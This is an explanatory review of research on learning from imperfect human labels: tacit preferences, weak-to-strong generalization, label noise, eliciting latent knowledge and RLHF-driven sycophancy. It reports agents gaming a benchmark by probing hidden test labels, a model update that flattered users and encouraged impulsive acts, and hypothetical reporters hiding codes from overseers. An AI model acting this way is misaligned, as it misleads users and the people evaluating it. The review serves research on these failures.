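Two people looked for what the criteria missed. For each task, they compared 50 texts that the full model rated much higher than the articulated model did with texts that the two models rated similarly. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but struggled to describe them in more detail. Adding their observations to the criteria closed no more than 0.025 of the gap.

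The gap also tended to be wider when more people took part in a decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. In academia, criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. In fiction, they captured everything the full model could predict about editors' best-of lists, but only 57% for crowd ratings of stories.

Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in a group whose norms keep changing. A simpler possibility is that a crowd combines many people's standards, each easier to describe separately. The researchers tested part of this explanation by building separate criteria for different subfields, and the gap remained. But they had data on individual raters only for peer review, so they could not test it more broadly.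 A single labeller might therefore have a smaller gap than a crowd, or a larger one if her views are unusual.

### What happens when stated criteria make the choice

Small differences in prediction can change which text a model selects. Spangher and colleagues measured this with *selection regret*. They took groups of competing texts, such as answers to the same question, in which people had chosen some and passed over others. Each model picked its favourite, and regret was how much more often people had chosen the full model's favourite than the articulated model's. These are some of their results:

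| Decision to predict | Advantage of the full model | Odds in its favour when the two picks differed |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of academic papers | 17.1 percentage points | 4.4 to 1 |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 10.9 points | 2.1 to 1 |
| Accepted answers on a mathematics website | 6.7 points | 1.4 to 1 |
| Papers selected for special presentations | 6.5 points | 1.3 to 1 |
| Upvotes for stories | 6.1 points | 1.5 to 1 |

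The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. A small articulability gap did not guarantee low regret. On the mathematics website, accepted answers had a smaller gap than votes but about five times the regret, because the models scored the competing answers as closer in quality.

Spangher and colleagues also examined how the two models rank new texts, as they would if used to train an AI writer. Each prompt had 18 responses from language models, plus human-written ones. On average, the full model's top-ranked text placed at about the 70th percentile on the articulated model's list, while the articulated model's top-ranked text placed at only about the 60th percentile on the full model's.

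They conclude that selecting for stated criteria loses unstated preferences, while selecting with the full model loses less of what people can state. For a prompt about a necromancer, the articulated model gave its highest rank to a scene between a master and an apprentice. About half of the scene was dialogue, and it had top marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The full model gave its highest rank to a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top choice around 10th out of 22.

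This evidence is suggestive but limited. No human readers judged the new stories, so the experiment shows that the two models disagree but not which was right. They disagree partly by design, because the full model received the scores on the written criteria plus other information that the articulated model lacked. Neither model's favourite came close to the top of the other's list, so choosing the full model's favourite also meant accepting a lower score from the articulated model. The researchers only picked the best of about twenty texts. Training an AI writer with either model might have had a much larger or smaller effect.

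### Predicting a verdict and correcting it

Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, but they still define the gap by what one set of models fails to predict. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. A nurse who has broken bad news to hundreds of patients might be better than an automatic search at describing when to hold back survival rates.

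The decisions they studied also differ from a labeller's. Most reflect the views of several people, and many reflect more than quality. For example, citations partly measure attention, and a decision to accept a software change depends on the maintainer's priorities. Labellers also know they are taking part in an evaluation. Spangher and colleagues suggest that people who know this tend to give the preferences they can put into words, so their labels might reflect fewer tacit preferences.

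The main difficulty for the labeller is that a student could learn her unstated errors in the same way as her unstated preferences. Suppose she gives the developer a list of criteria, but her labels also depend on two things she has not noticed. She favours replies that offer comfort when a patient sounds frightened, which she would endorse, and replies that resemble her own hospital's leaflets, which she would not. A full model trained on her labels would learn both patterns and so predict the labels better than her criteria do. The articulability gap would include both, so its size would not show how much of it she would want to keep.

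Removing spurious cues helps only if someone can identify them and knows they should not count. The researchers had to decide which features were irrelevant to quality, and they acknowledge that controlling for features such as length changes what the model predicts. Their language model could probably classify the time of a post as irrelevant, but resemblance to hospital leaflets would be harder to classify because it might reflect either familiarity or good medical writing.

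The most useful pairs to show her again would be those on which the full model and her written criteria disagree. She could see both replies at equal length, with the prognosis and no record of her earlier choice. If she chose the reply the full model predicted, and kept that choice after someone pointed out the pattern the model had learned, her labels probably contained a preference she had been unable to state, though she might also have formed it during this second review. If she rejected the pattern, the full model's more accurate predictions of her labels would have come from learning one of her mistakes.

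## How a student can outperform the labels it learns from

A linear model fitted to a person's judgments averages out her random errors but keeps her biases. A large pretrained model can sometimes correct consistent mistakes too, because it may have learned the right answer in pretraining. Researchers have mainly studied this on tasks with known answers, such as science questions and chess puzzles.

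### Language tasks and chess

Burns and colleagues used language benchmarks made up of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question was correct. Students that simply trained on the weak labels recovered more than 20% of the performance gap, even when their pretraining had used many orders of magnitude more computing power than their supervisors'. With the same supervisor, larger students tended to recover more, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

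The pattern reversed in chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best move. The PGR fell as students grew. It could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Training in stages helped. The small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the largest model. The same procedure made little difference on language tasks.

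Many students improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors, sometimes before they had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping each student at its peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed the same pattern mathematically in small neural networks. With plentiful data, the student corrects labels early in training, but further training can undo some of the benefit.

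### Rewarding the student's own confidence

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the training penalty, which they call an *auxiliary confidence loss*:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

where

- f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes" on example x.
- f_w(x) is the probability the supervisor gives to "yes".
- f̂(x) is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1.
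- CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a mismatch between a prediction and its target.
- α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

This is equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × f̂(x). Suppose the supervisor gives a false claim a 70% chance of being true and the student gives it 20%. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%. The student becomes slightly more confident that the claim is false, whereas training on the supervisor's label alone would pull it towards 70%.

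The extra term contains no information about the right answer, so it can also strengthen a mistake. If the student gave a false claim an 80% chance of being true and the supervisor gave it 30%, the target would be 82.5%. The method relies on the student's early guesses being better than the labels. Burns and colleagues therefore raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training. They also set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounded to "yes", matching the true proportion.

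With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using one with half a billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of them, but the average advantage was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had also found little effect at roughly this size gap, so the two results are compatible.

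### Mistakes that do not fit

These experiments show that students can correct wrong labels, although the training penalty alone would lead us to expect students to copy them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proposes that a student corrects a mistake when copying it would also make the student get similar examples wrong.

Suppose the labeller checks medical claims instead of comparing replies. She sees three true claims, each in five different wordings. She knows the first two are true but sometimes misreads them. The third contradicts her belief that Hodgkin lymphoma is nearly always fatal, so she rejects four of its wordings and accepts the other only by accident.

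| True claim | Wordings she accepts | Wordings she rejects | Student's answer to all five | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin lowers blood sugar | 4 | 1 | True | 0 |
| Asthma narrows the airways | 3 | 2 | True | 0 |
| Treatment cures most people with Hodgkin lymphoma | 1 | 4 | False | 5 |

The student in the table treats different wordings of a claim alike and fits as many labels as it can. It makes five errors, compared with its supervisor's seven. It corrects all her misreadings, but it also replaces her one correct answer about Hodgkin lymphoma with a wrong one. A student that could treat every wording separately would reproduce all seven of her errors.

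Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan turn this idea into a bound. They call similar examples, such as paraphrases, *neighbours*. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, under some further conditions,

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + a × (1 − 1.5c)

Here a is the share of labels that are wrong, which must be below half, and c measures how closely the correctly labelled examples connect to the mislabelled ones. If c is 0.9, any large enough group that makes up 50% of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among at least 45% of the mislabelled ones. If 20% of the labels are wrong, c is 0.9 and the student disagrees with 20% of the labels, the student's error is at most 13%. A more general version only requires the student to treat most neighbours alike.

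One test of the theory used film reviews and a deliberately crude supervisor. The supervisor labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. Among the negative reviews that received a label, the supervisor mislabelled about 11% and the student about 4%. Among the positive ones, the supervisor mislabelled about 33% and the student about 35%. The measured value of c was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so the theory correctly predicted where the student was likely to improve.

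The student also classified most of the unlabelled reviews correctly, misclassifying 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones. A student that saw only word counts could have copied the rule perfectly but would have learned nothing about these reviews. Performance therefore depends as much on what the student can represent as on the quality of the labels.

When a labeller compares replies, the student is more likely to correct the labeller's misreadings than the labeller's preference for length. A pretrained model can easily tell long replies from short ones, so it can learn to favour long evasive replies without changing which reply it prefers when the lengths are equal. In initial experiments, Burns and colleagues likewise found that students improved more when the errors were harder to imitate.

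### What disagreement guarantees

If a student improves by failing to fit its supervisor's mistakes, the size of that failure should show how much it has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for tasks where the answer is a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's, and the error of each is its average squared difference from the truth. Suppose two wordings of a claim both deserve a score of 1, but the supervisor gives them 1 and 0.4. A student that must score both wordings equally fits these labels best with 0.7. The supervisor's error is (0² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.18, and the misfit is (0.3² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.09. The student's error is also 0.09, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

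The proof treats everything the student could learn as a region of space, with the truth inside it and the supervisor's labels outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the labels. The lines from that point to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is therefore at least the student's squared distance from the labels plus its squared distance from the truth.

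This argument requires the region to be convex, meaning that the student can represent the average of any two functions it can represent. That holds when training adjusts only a model's last layer, but generally not when it adjusts the whole network. The argument also requires that the student can represent the truth and that it finds the best possible fit. Charikar and colleagues show that small departures from these last two conditions add small error terms.

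The student's gain is at least the misfit and can be larger. Disagreement alone is not enough, since a student that contradicted its supervisor at random would get no guarantee. The theorem also guarantees no gain when the student can fit the labels exactly. For example, if the labeller's scores equal candour plus a bonus for length, a student that can represent both can reach zero misfit by learning her bias towards length.

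Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, extend the result to tasks where models assign probabilities to answers. They measure disagreement with *KL divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities and gives a different result depending on which comes first. Ordinary training uses the *forward* version, which penalises a student heavily for giving almost no probability to an answer when the supervisor gives it a meaningful probability. The *reverse* version penalises the student heavily for giving a meaningful probability to an answer when the supervisor gives it almost none. A student trained with the reverse version can concentrate on the supervisor's high-probability answers and give less weight to its low-probability ones.

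Under assumptions like those of Charikar and colleagues, training with reverse KL guarantees that the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. Yao and colleagues also prove that, with either forward or reverse KL, the gain cannot exceed a constant times the square root of the disagreement, so a student that agrees closely with its supervisor cannot be much better. In their experiments on preference data, reverse KL usually did better than forward KL, but they warn that it may amplify extreme noise. Both forward and reverse KL are zero when the student matches the supervisor exactly, so switching to reverse KL does not remove a bias that the student can fit perfectly.

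Other theories attribute the improvement to greater capacity, stronger penalties on complicated solutions, or stopping training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student needs any such advantage. A student with the same capacity as its teacher may still be unable to copy the teacher exactly from a limited number of labels. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes simple two-layer networks in which the improvement can be large because the student's error can shrink with the square of the teacher's. Reducing the teacher's error to a tenth could then reduce the student's to about a hundredth. The paper also identifies conditions in which the student gains less or nothing.

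### Labels that point to something the student knows

A strong student may need the labels only to learn which task to do. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues develop this idea in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (2025) by teaching models to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, a small model answered like a pirate but named John Wayne. The correct answer is Paul Newman, which the larger GPT-3.5 could give.

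Fine-tuning larger student models directly on the small models' answers taught them the style but made them less accurate. One student, asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", greeted the user like a pirate and offered no rhymes. The alternative was to put a few of the small models' answers in the student's prompt as examples, have it answer the remaining questions itself, and then fine-tune it on its own answers. With such examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 gave Paul Newman as the answer to one question and still sounded like a pirate.

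In one comparison, a seven-billion-parameter model supervised GPT-4o-mini, and another model scored the student's answers out of ten for content and style. Training on the student's own answers gave 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style. Training through an intermediate model gave 3.8 and 8.4. An approximation of the confidence loss gave 7.9 and 2.4, so the student kept its knowledge but learned little of the new style.

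Somerstep and colleagues model the student as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, with the weak examples shifting its belief towards one of them. They prove that the error from choosing a wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, though a worse supervisor has to provide more examples. But they assume that the supervisor's errors do not favour any competing concept. This is plausible for a pirate persona that gets film casts wrong, but doubtful for the labeller, because her errors favour "prefer the longer reply", a concept the student also knows.

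Burns and colleagues found related evidence in their models' internal activations. They trained a simple classifier to read the correct answers from a student's activations, and it reached 72% accuracy. When they first fine-tuned the student on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole student on correct labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even though many of those labels were wrong.

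Somerstep and colleagues object that beating the supervisor is too low a standard, and that a student has gained from weak labels only if it also beats the same model before fine-tuning. The chess results support this, since some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than they did without fine-tuning. In Somerstep and colleagues' mathematics tests, training GPT-3.5 directly on weak answers often made it less accurate.

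### When the student can predict its supervisor

All these explanations depend on the right answers being easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's errors. Both might be easy for a strong enough student. In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. With enough labels, the evidence should outweigh any fixed prior, and the student should learn the rules of thumb.

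Suppose a supervisor is right about 80% of claims. The student considers two explanations of the labels. The first is that they report the truth with 20% random error, and the second is that they report whatever this supervisor believes. The student begins a million times more confident in the first. In a typical set of ten labels, eight are right and two are wrong. The first explanation gives that set a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. If the student can predict the supervisor perfectly, the second gives it a probability of 1, which is about 149 times higher. After 20 labels the student still favors the first explanation by about 45 to 1, but after 30 labels it favors the second by about 3 to 1.

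Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors, although they had more capacity to learn them. Copying errors might still become a problem, but only with much stronger students, because reproducing a small model's odd mistakes may take far more capability than the small model has. It might appear sooner with human supervisors, who may be easier for a pretrained model to predict.

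A possible remedy is to treat each weak label as partial evidence and also limit the labels' total influence. Without that limit, halving the weight of every label would only delay imitation until the student had seen twice as many. In the example, the first ten labels could count in full, the next ten at half weight, the next ten at a quarter, and so on. Together, the labels would never count for more than 20 full ones, and the truth would remain favored by at least 45 to 1.

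This is a mathematical target and not yet a practical training method. Someone has to set the limit by deciding in advance how much the supervisor's labels should count. The limit also preserves the student's initial beliefs, which is useful if its medical knowledge is better than the labeller's. But if those beliefs include a firm, mistaken idea of when she would put comfort before candour, a limited number of effective labels may never correct it.

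### Deciding which labels to trust

A developer can try to identify the bad labels instead of reducing the weight of every label. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 80%, they train the student on its own answer. Otherwise they train it on the supervisor's label, after moving that label slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

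They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise a model with 14 billion parameters, and measured the PGR on three sets of questions:

| Training method | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Commonsense reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Reverse KL | 48% | 6% | 31% |
| Selective training | 65% | 15% | 35% |

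With a better supervisor, selective training reached 71%, 41% and 45%. But the student needed correct labels from other datasets to learn which questions it could answer correctly. Such labels are available for science and reading questions, but correct labels for the labeller's preferences would have to come from something more reliable than her ordinary labels.

*Trust Functions* (2026) uses the model's internal activations to judge which weak labels to trust, and describes the result as "near-lossless". Wen and colleagues set AI agents to work on the problem, and the agents nearly closed the gap on one dataset. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

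Some of their methods resemble the theories above. One kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the data, including the labels of neighbouring examples, and reached 0.75. Another estimated when the supervisor was likely to be wrong, then used Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's labels with the student's predictions, and reached 0.78.

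The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching how the PGR changed. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which were correct, so they needed neither the supervisor's labels nor the student's knowledge. Wen and colleagues therefore used mathematics and coding only to test methods the agents had developed on chat preferences. The best method improved results on both, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the student's initial answers were much weaker.

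When Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved accuracy by half a point, which was within the noise. The method needs the student to have fairly clear judgments before training, and the model's initial preferences on these comparisons were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect a better way of asking the model for its judgment would have helped, since they had only asked it to choose A or B without reasoning first.

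## Which labelling errors a student copies

Two sets of labels with the same number of mistakes can teach a student different things. Suppose a labeller compares candid replies with evasive ones and, without errors, would prefer the candid reply 90% of the time. If 20% of her labels flip at random, she chooses it 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the candid reply still scores higher, but its lead falls from 2.20 points to 1.05.

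Now suppose she makes mistakes only when the evasive reply is much longer. These pairs are a third of the total, and 60% of her labels on them flip. She therefore marks the candid reply as better in 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of them, so on these pairs the student learns the opposite preference and scores the long evasive reply 0.32 points higher.

| Labels | Share flipped | Candid reply chosen, similar lengths | Candid reply chosen, evasive reply longer | Candid reply chosen overall |
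|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Random flips | 20% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Flips caused by length | 20% | 90% | 42% | 74% |

A developer who knew only the last column and the share of wrong labels could not tell the two faulty sets apart.

If a share f of labels flips at random, a true rate p becomes 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5), which stays on the same side of 50% as p if f is below a half. More labels can make up for the weaker signal. With 20% of labels flipped, a student needs nearly three times as many to detect a slight preference.

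More labels do not restore the strength of a preference. With 20% of labels flipped, a reply she would choose 99% of the time leads by 1.35 points instead of 4.60. That is only slightly more than the 1.05-point lead, at the same flip rate, of a reply she would choose 90% of the time. A developer who knew the flip rate could reverse the calculation, but no one can work out that rate from the labels alone.

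### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested this contrast on science questions. They took the numerical features that a mid-sized model computes for each question and trained a simple classifier on some of them as the supervisor. The student was the same kind of classifier with access to all the features, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly. It did little better than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels more often than those labels were right.

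When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It had removed the random errors and copied the patterned ones, much as a linear model of a psychologist's judgments does.

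A similar experiment used language models. Each set of labels started out correct, and just enough were flipped to match a small model's accuracy. In some sets the flips were random. In others they fell on the longest questions, the shortest, or those where a strong model was least sure or most confidently right. The students' results varied widely. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. When the flips fell on the longest questions, students learned these mistakes much faster than they learned a real small model's mistakes.

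Of these errors, mistakes on the longest questions most resemble the labeller's preference for long replies, although her bias is less regular. The researchers flipped the label on every question above a certain length, while she only sometimes chooses a reply because it is long.

Students also copied some of the mistakes of real small models. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and its student agrees with it on 80. The student must have copied at least 10 mistakes, because only 70 of the supervisor's answers were correct. On language tasks, chess and preference comparisons, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Stopping training at the students' peak performance, before they learned more of these mistakes, would have raised the PGR by about five percentage points on preference comparisons and about three times that on language tasks.

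The confidence loss, which rewards a student for confidence in its own answers, reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels it had trained on.

### Flipping preference labels on purpose

Wu's participants rarely noticed when a response they had rejected was presented as their choice. To measure how wrong preference labels affect reward models, Wu also trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 public comparisons of AI responses after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in up to half of the pairs. Wu then measured how far each model scored preferred responses above rejected ones in 8,552 new pairs with unaltered labels.

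The preferred response's average lead halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The calculation above gives similar figures. Flipping 20% of labels roughly halves a lead of 2.20 points, and flipping 25% halves a very small lead. A model whose average lead has halved may therefore still rank responses correctly.

The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With half flipped, accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing. But even with 10% flipped, the model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. The model must have got about 6% of pairs newly wrong and about 5% newly right for accuracy to fall by only 0.9 points. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss nearly all of these changes.

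Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the clearest cases left it largely intact. Flipping close calls changed the smaller model's ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for clear cases and 20% for random flips. This is surprising, because a wrong label on a nearly tied pair contradicts only a slight preference. Wu's explanation is that close calls supply much of what a reward model learns.

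This matters for tacit preferences because the pairs the labeller finds hardest reveal the most about when she thinks comfort should come before candour. But Wu reversed every label in the selected group, which is a severe patterned error. A labeller who is torn over these pairs would choose inconsistently, which would make the student less confident about her view without teaching it the opposite.

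To see the effect on an assistant's replies, Wu had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained on the original labels then scored the choices. By its scores, choosing with a clean reward model improved the response by 0.335 points, while choosing with a model trained on half-flipped labels barely improved it. Yet every corrupted model gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. The judge was also imperfect, since it was trained on labels from annotators who agreed with the dataset's creators on only about 63% of comparisons.

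Randomly flipping labels also strengthened the model's preference for longer responses. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. With half flipped, the labels contain no information, yet the model still tended to rank longer responses higher, so the tendency must have come from the model or the way it was trained. Random errors can therefore leave a student with little except the biases it already has, even though they may not teach it new ones.

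### Predicting the supervisor

A student could copy many patterned errors at once by learning to predict the person who makes them. The Alignment Research Center describes a general version of this problem, *eliciting latent knowledge*, in *ARC's first technical report*. In its standard example, an AI predicts what a camera will show in a room with a diamond, and a second model, the *reporter*, answers questions about what happened there. People train the reporter on simple cases they understand.

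The reporter might become a *direct translator*, which reports what the first AI has worked out about the room, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the right answers in training. If a thief later takes the diamond and hacks the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator will report that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator will report that it is still there.

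The center offered prizes for training methods that would produce a direct translator and received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists the main ideas, each with a way it could fail:

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is happening in the room | The reporter picks at random among events that fit the video |
| Penalise a reporter that would help another model predict people | The reporter simulates a person in a scrambled form that other models cannot use |
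| Reward answers that another AI finds useful | The reporter hides a code in its choice of words |
| Require similar answers when the first AI's internal state is similar | A tiny internal change, like adding the word "not", stands for a large change in the room |

The center imagined these failures as worst cases, and nobody had observed them in a trained model. They show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work.

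Training pushes the labeller's student harder towards simulating a person than it pushes the reporter, because the student's labels include the labeller's mistakes, while the reporter's training answers are all correct.

Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answers trivial for the student to predict by adding them to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the loss still helped on several tasks. This is an extreme case, since no real student would find the labeller's verdict written in the patient's message, but it shows that the gains in the main experiments depended on the supervisor being hard to predict.

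The right moment to comfort a patient, by the labeller's standards, depends on her opinion, unlike whether the diamond is in the room. A penalty on every form of human simulation would therefore remove part of what the student is supposed to learn.

### Flattery as a patterned error

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI models to endorse what a user believes, even when the user is wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment with hypothetical disputes in which participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 0.63 points higher than that of other responses. They were also more likely to say they would use the model again, by 0.82 points. The sycophantic responses made them feel more in the right, by 2.08 points, and less inclined to repair the relationship, by 1.34 points. A person who labels responses to their own messages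 may therefore reward flattery and never recognise it as a mistake, because the flattery has changed their view of the situation.

Flattery may sway people less when they judge responses to someone else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote AI responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as flattery, length or jargon, and had three people judge each pair. These people preferred the more sycophantic version about half the time. Four reward models chose it at a similar rate, but three commercial language models used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing human labellers with AI judges could therefore increase sycophancy.

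The reward models' overall rate was close to the human one, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the individual pairs. On the rewritten jargon pairs, they disagreed with the majority more than half the time, usually because they favoured the jargon. In a sample of their training data, when only one response contained jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time.

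Across the study's five features, a stronger presence of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. This suggests that reward models can turn a slight imbalance in the labels into a strong preference. The comparison is imperfect because different people labelled the training data, and the rewriting may have made each feature easier to notice.

Training the reward models further on examples that marked the exaggerated version as worse reduced their disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. For sycophancy, it increased disagreement from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already chosen flattery slightly less often than people did, so the correction moved them further from human judgments.

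Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a bias in the labels can grow when an assistant learns from a reward model. In an idealised form of that training,

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose labellers choose a reply that endorses a user's false belief over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The endorsing reply then leads by 0.41 points. If the assistant endorsed the belief 20% of the time before training, it will do so 27% of the time when β is 1, 66% when β is 5 and 94% when β is 10. An assistant that never endorsed the belief would have nothing to amplify.

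The researchers tested how often reward models favour sycophantic replies, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

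Their proposed remedy penalises replies that endorse a false belief just enough to stop sycophancy from rising during training. They prove that this is the smallest change that would work, but they did not test it on an assistant. The remedy also requires a way to recognise false beliefs, which a weak supervisor may not have.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a message also labels the replies to it, because that person holds the misconception it contains. They did not test this either. The difference between the flattered participants and the outside judges fits the conjecture, but the two experiments used different kinds of flattery.

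*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

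OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it and began withdrawing it three days later. This explanation comes from OpenAI, which did not run an experiment to isolate the effect of the ratings. It is still a plausible example of how a patterned error escapes notice, because user approval could not reveal a fault that users liked.

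### Labels given under strain

A person's working conditions can affect how they label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that long exposure to stressful or distressing material may change which replies people prefer. A reward model would then learn the average of their preferences in different states, weighted by how many labels they gave in each.

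Suppose the labeller chooses the candid reply 70% of the time when she is rested, but only 40% of the time after hours of reading frightened messages. If she gives half of her labels in each state, she chooses the candid reply 55% of the time overall. If she gives 80% of them under strain, she chooses it only 46% of the time, and the student learns the opposite ranking.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that such effects average out if they are independent and have no overall direction. If strain usually pushes people towards comforting replies, the effect remains however many people label the data, even if each person's state is independent of everyone else's. Labellers who share working conditions may also agree with each other because they are under the same strain, and a check based on agreement would then count their labels as reliable.

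The paper argues only that this effect could happen. It makes five testable predictions and describes an audit, but reports no measurements. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less from people who compare chatbot replies, though the two groups may overlap if companies move workers between these tasks. A developer with timestamps and labeller identities could look for the effect by comparing how the same people label similar pairs early and late in a shift.

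### The part of an error that reaches the student

Several of these results depend on which errors a student is able to express. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, calculate this exactly for simple linear students that learn numerical scores. They divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part that it cannot represent, which it filters out:

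supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A

Here A is the error the student would make even with correct labels, and each error is an average squared distance from the truth. If A is zero, the student's gain equals the filtered part, as Charikar and colleagues proved for a single supervisor.

Suppose two nurses each score replies with an error of 5. For the first nurse, 1 comes from a fondness for long replies and 4 from misreadings that the student cannot represent. For the second, 4 comes from the fondness for long replies and 1 from such misreadings. If the student can represent length and A is zero, its error is 1 after learning from the first nurse and 4 after learning from the second. In an example by Li and Cai, the supervisors' average error is also 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

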